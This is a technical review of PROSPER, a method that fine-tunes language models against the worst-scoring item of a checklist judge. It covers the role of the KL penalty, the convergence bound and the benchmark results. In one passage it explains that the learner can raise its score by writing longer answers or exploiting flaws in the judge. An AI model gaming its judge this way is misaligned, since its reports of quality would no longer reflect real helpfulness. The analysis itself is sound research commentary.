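1. Draw $M$ responses from the current policy and $M$ from the reference policy, and ask the judge to compare them on every criterion.
2. Estimate $-\beta\log Z_k$ for each criterion and keep the lowest.
3. Score new responses on that criterion by their win rates against the $M$ reference responses, giving more weight to those that beat the current policy.
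4. Run the regression to get the next policy.

### What the penalty changes

In the two-criterion example, $a$ always beats $b$ on criterion 1 and $b$ always beats $a$ on criterion 2. If the reference policy is uniform and the learner plays $a$ with probability $p$,

$$V = \tfrac12\min(p,\,1-p) - \beta\log\frac{1+e^{-1/(2\beta)}}{2}.$$

At $\beta = 1$, the even mixture scores about 0.469 and the policy that always answers $a$ scores 0.219. At $\beta = 0.1$, the scores are 0.319 and 0.069. The penalty adds the same amount to every policy's score, so for every $\beta$ the even mixture is best and scores 0.25 more than always answering $a$. In the update, the response that does better on the worst criterion always scores 50 points more than the other. Starting from 80% $a$, PROSPER would therefore follow the same path as a learner that faces the exact worst reply in every round.

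A higher $V$ at $\beta = 1$ doesn't mean a better guarantee against a rival with no KL penalty. A rival that always answers $a$ has a KL divergence of 0.693 from the uniform policy. The bound for the even mixture is then 0.469 − 0.693, which is negative and therefore uninformative, although the mixture wins 25% of the time on criterion 1. At $\beta = 0.1$ the bound is 24.9%, very close to the actual win rate.

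The choice of $\beta$ matters more when the reference policy is lopsided. Suppose it answers $a$ 90% of the time:

| $\beta$ | How often the winner plays $a$ | Worst-criterion win rate against an unrestricted rival |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 90% | 5% |
| 1 | 90% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 71% | 14% |
| 0.01 | 52% | 24% |
| Close to 0 | 50% | 25% |

As $\beta$ grows, the comparator stays at the reference policy, and $V$ becomes the learner's lowest win rate against it. In this game the win rates on the two criteria always add up to 100%, so the learner can't do better than copy the reference policy and tie on both. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the comparator can use any response the reference policy can produce, and the solution approaches the Blackwell winner.

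On a single criterion, the solution approaches the minimax winner only when $\beta$ is small. In the three-group example with a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 0.1$, the policy with the highest $V$ plays $a$, $b$ and $c$ about 58%, 30% and 12% of the time. In the worst case it wins 46.6% of the time, slightly less than the 47.5% for the solution of the Nash game with the same penalty on both players. A large $\beta$ removes most of the protection against cycles, and with a very large $\beta$ the policy always answers $b$, which a reward model trained on balanced comparisons would score highest.

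Zhang and colleagues give a reason for the penalty besides making the formula possible. Without it, an adversary that can pick both the criterion and any rival might make every policy look equally bad. For example, if the judge always prefers the longer answer and answers can be any length, every policy's worst case is 0. The penalty is large for very long rivals, because the reference policy hardly ever writes them, so adding it makes $V$ differ between policies. But $V$ is then higher for policies that write longer answers, so the learner can always raise its score by writing more.

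This happens because PROSPER, unlike RLHF and the regularised Nash methods, does not penalise the learner itself. If an answer that exploits a flaw in the judge beats the reference policy's usual answers on every criterion, the learner is likely to adopt it.

### The convergence guarantee

Zhang and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.2 that, after $T$ rounds, at least one version $\hat\pi$ of the policy satisfies

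$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) \;\le\; O\!\left(\sqrt{1/T} + \sqrt{C\,\varepsilon}\right),$$

where $\pi^*$ is a Maximum Entropy Blackwell Winner. The regression error $\varepsilon$ bounds the average squared loss in every round. The coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest value of $\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ over all responses, so it is large if the best policy often writes something that the reference policy rarely does.

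The proof follows the argument for learning against best responses, so it needs neither the min-max value nor antisymmetry. The guarantee covers the best version, not the last, so a developer would have to estimate $V$ for each version to know which to keep.

Written out, the bound in the proof is

$$2A\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal Y|}{T}} + \sqrt{10\,C\,\varepsilon}.$$

Here $|\mathcal Y|$ is the number of possible responses, and $A$ is the most that any response's fitted score can differ from the policy's average. $A$ is at most 1 if the regression is exact. With $10^{500}$ possible responses, getting the first term below 5 points takes about 1.8 million rounds. This number is so large partly because the proof assumes that training starts from a uniform policy, although the algorithm starts from the reference policy. Using the reference policy in the calculation replaces $\ln|\mathcal Y|$ with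 $\ln C$, which reduces the number of rounds to about 11,000 for $C = 1{,}000$.

The second term is harder to reduce. At $C = 1{,}000$, keeping it below 5 points requires a typical regression error of about 0.05 percentage points in the difference between two scores. Even 1,000 is optimistic. If the best policy always gives one particular response that the reference policy writes once in a million tries, $C$ is a million. Because the learner has no penalty, nothing in the objective keeps $\pi^*$ close to the reference policy.

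Zhang and colleagues consider accurate regression a reasonable assumption for modern deep networks. The theorem depends mainly on this assumption, because $V$ is concave in the probabilities of whole responses but generally not in a network's weights. Gradient descent on the weights can get stuck at a poor fit. The theorem does not rule this out, and a poor fit makes $\varepsilon$ larger. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a similar warning about methods that apply Blackwell's repeated-game strategy to RLHF. Their theory assumes exact best responses, but a real system trains a non-convex network with approximate, learned values.

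A smaller concern is that the comparator's formula describes a distribution over all responses that networks of the permitted size may be unable to produce. If so, $V$ is lower than the learner's true worst case against those networks. The guarantee still holds, but training may prepare the policy for comparators that no permitted network can implement.

### Two rounds and two samples

The experiments are far from the conditions of the theorem. Zhang and colleagues train each model for two epochs, each consisting of generation, scoring and optimisation, so $T = 2$. The bound then exceeds 1 even for a prompt with three possible responses, which makes it vacuous because $V$ lies between 0 and 1.

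They also set $M = 2$, so for each prompt the comparator chooses between two responses from the reference policy. Suppose one in ten of the reference policy's responses beats the current policy 90% of the time on some criterion, while the current policy wins 60% of the time against the rest. At $\beta = 0.1$, the exact score on that criterion is 0.32. Two samples include none of the strong responses 81% of the time, and the estimate is then 0.60. Even with perfect verdicts, the average estimate is 0.52. A small sample has a similar effect to a large $\beta$ because it keeps the comparator near the typical behaviour of the reference policy.

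Sampling noise also affects which criterion is chosen. If ten checklist items have similar true scores, noise mostly determines which one gets the lowest estimate. Over many prompts, these errors may average out, and the policy would then learn from items chosen almost at random. It would still learn more often from harder items when the scores differ widely.

For each checklist item, the judge, Qwen3-14B, rates the first response against the second on a five-point scale from much worse to much better, and Zhang and colleagues rescale the average rating to lie between 0 and 1. A response that is always somewhat better gets 0.75, the same as one that is much better half the time and equal half the time. The game's values therefore reflect how strongly the judge prefers a response, which a count of wins would ignore, but they don't measure how often the policy wins.

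To build the training pairs, Zhang and colleagues take four more responses per prompt and form all possible pairs within each prompt. They then pool the pairs across prompts and keep the 15% with the largest score gaps in the first epoch and the top 17% in the second. They say this improves the model, and interpret it as dropping pairs on which the judge was unsure. Prompts whose responses have similar scores then have little influence, although cycles are most common on these prompts.

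PROSPER trains only one policy, but scoring responses with its judge took about 800 GPU-hours per epoch, compared with 32 for generating them and 24 for training. The judge now does most of the computation needed to find a comparator, instead of a second network.

### Results for the 3B and 7B models

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on WildChecklists. Their main baseline is Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF; Viswanathan and colleagues, 2025), which scores each response separately on every item and takes a weighted sum of the scores, with weights written by a language model. The sum gives each response a single number, so it always produces a ranking, although Zhang and colleagues say that combining scores this way can lead to cyclic preferences. They re-implemented RLCF with PROSPER's regression method. The two methods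 still differ in more than how they combine scores, because RLCF's judge is given one response at a time and PROSPER's is given two.

Two ablations each remove one of the adversary's choices. In the single-verdict version (PROSPER-JC), the judge reads the whole checklist and gives one rating. In the fixed-comparator version (PROSPER-VB), the comparator is always the reference policy, which corresponds to a very large $\beta$.

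GPT-5-mini judged the results on AlpacaEval 2, with and without the length correction, and on Arena-Hard, with and without a correction for style.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B starting model | 37.1 | 25.32 | 42.4 | 44.2 |
| RLCF | 41.4 | 17.24 | 42.5 | 43.9 |
| Single verdict | 55.3 | 38.21 | 44.2 | 42.0 |
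| Fixed comparator | 51.2 | 33.64 | 47.6 | 45.5 |
| PROSPER | 55.4 | 37.61 | 49.2 | 46.1 |
| 3B starting model | 24.1 | 12.79 | 20.6 | 19.6 |
| RLCF | 26.2 | 11.62 | 22.8 | 22.9 |
| Single verdict | 24.7 | 7.4 | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| Fixed comparator | 34.8 | 19.99 | 25.1 | 23.6 |
| PROSPER | 35.8 | 20.94 | 26.0 | 24.6 |

PROSPER clearly improves on the starting models. At 7B, however, its gain on Arena-Hard falls from 6.8 points to 1.9 after the style correction, so much of it probably comes from presentation. The gain on AlpacaEval 2 shrinks proportionally less, from 18.3 points to 12.3 after the length correction. Zhang and colleagues also used Arena-Hard scores to choose the share of pairs to keep, which makes that benchmark a less trustworthy test.

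PROSPER's lead over RLCF depends on which version of RLCF it is compared with. Zhang and colleagues call their re-implementation comparable to the model that Viswanathan and colleagues released, and on three of the four columns it is. But on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2, the released model scores 28.08, almost 11 points more than the re-implementation, which reduces PROSPER's lead from 20.4 points to 9.5.

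Separate verdicts help in most columns. The 7B single-verdict model ties with PROSPER on AlpacaEval 2 and scores slightly higher after the length correction, but that difference is well within the noise. The 3B single-verdict model does much worse than PROSPER on the same benchmark and falls below its own starting model after the length correction. It is hard to see why a checklist's value would depend so much on model size. The paper lists only one random seed, so one bad training run could explain the difference between the two sizes.

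The adversarial comparator seems to add little. PROSPER beats the fixed-comparator version in all eight comparisons, but by only about 1 point in six of them. It leads by about 4 points in the other two, the AlpacaEval 2 columns at 7B. One would expect small gains if the comparator only chooses between two samples. Zhang and colleagues don't list $\beta$ among their hyperparameters, so it is unclear how free the comparator was even in principle.

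They also report five benchmarks to check for side effects. On the instruction-following test IFEval, the 7B model falls from 71.16 to 69.50 with PROSPER and rises to 73.75 with the fixed comparator. The drop is small enough to be chance, but it is disappointing because a method that trains on the worst item of a checklist should do well on this kind of test. TruthfulQA falls from 68.42 to 65.97, and the other trained models drop by about as much. MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag barely change.

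In head-to-head comparisons on 500 held-out prompts, PROSPER's responses beat the 7B starting model's about three quarters of the time and RLCF's about two thirds of the time. PROSPER also beat both ablations. The judge was Qwen3-14B, the same model that PROSPER trained against. RLCF was trained on judge verdicts in a different format, so the comparison probably favours PROSPER.

These win rates also average over the items on each checklist. PROSPER is meant to protect the worst item, but none of the reported results measures performance on that item. A policy could win three quarters of its comparisons on average and still lose on the same item every time. A direct test would measure each prompt's lowest win rate across items, against both the reference policy and an adversary trained to beat the model, with a judge that wasn't used in training.

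### Runs by other developers

Another group has trained PROSPER models as baselines for its own method, Nash Bargaining Preference Optimization (NBPO), and reports each criterion separately. The undated Hugging Face model card for *Llama-3.1-8B-TLDR-PROSPER* describes a Llama model trained for 300 steps to summarise posts, with Qwen3-32B as judge. Against the reference policy on 100 held-out prompts, the model wins about 91% of comparisons on coverage, 85% on helpfulness and 56% on faithfulness, but only 36% on conciseness. The reference policy would tie with itself at 50% on all four criteria, so by this measure PROSPER lowered the worst criterion's win rate, which it is meant to protect.

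The result is too large to be sampling noise, which is at most about 5 points with 100 prompts, but it isn't decisive against the concept. The card doesn't give $\beta$. If $\beta$ is large, the objective is the lowest win rate against the reference policy, and training must have lowered it. If $\beta$ is small, the objective could still have risen, because the starting model may do much worse against the strongest rivals than against itself. Exact updates should push conciseness back up once it becomes the weakest criterion, so poor estimates of the worst criterion or too few training steps could also explain the result.

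A second card, Hugging Face's *Qwen3-8B-PROSPER-baseline*, reports much smaller changes. The model's win rates are 54.0% on helpfulness, 51.7% on instruction following, 51.6% on honesty and 49.8% on truthfulness. The card concludes that PROSPER is the only rule compared that leaves a criterion below the reference policy, but a shortfall of 0.16 points on 100 prompts is too small to support that conclusion.

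Both cards score the finished model with the training judge, as Zhang and colleagues do in their head-to-head contests. The same group used two other models as judges in Hugging Face's *NBPO HelpSteer2 four-objective panel*, on 500 prompts. Its bargaining method averaged a 58.2% win rate against the reference policy, but only 47.1% on its worst criterion.
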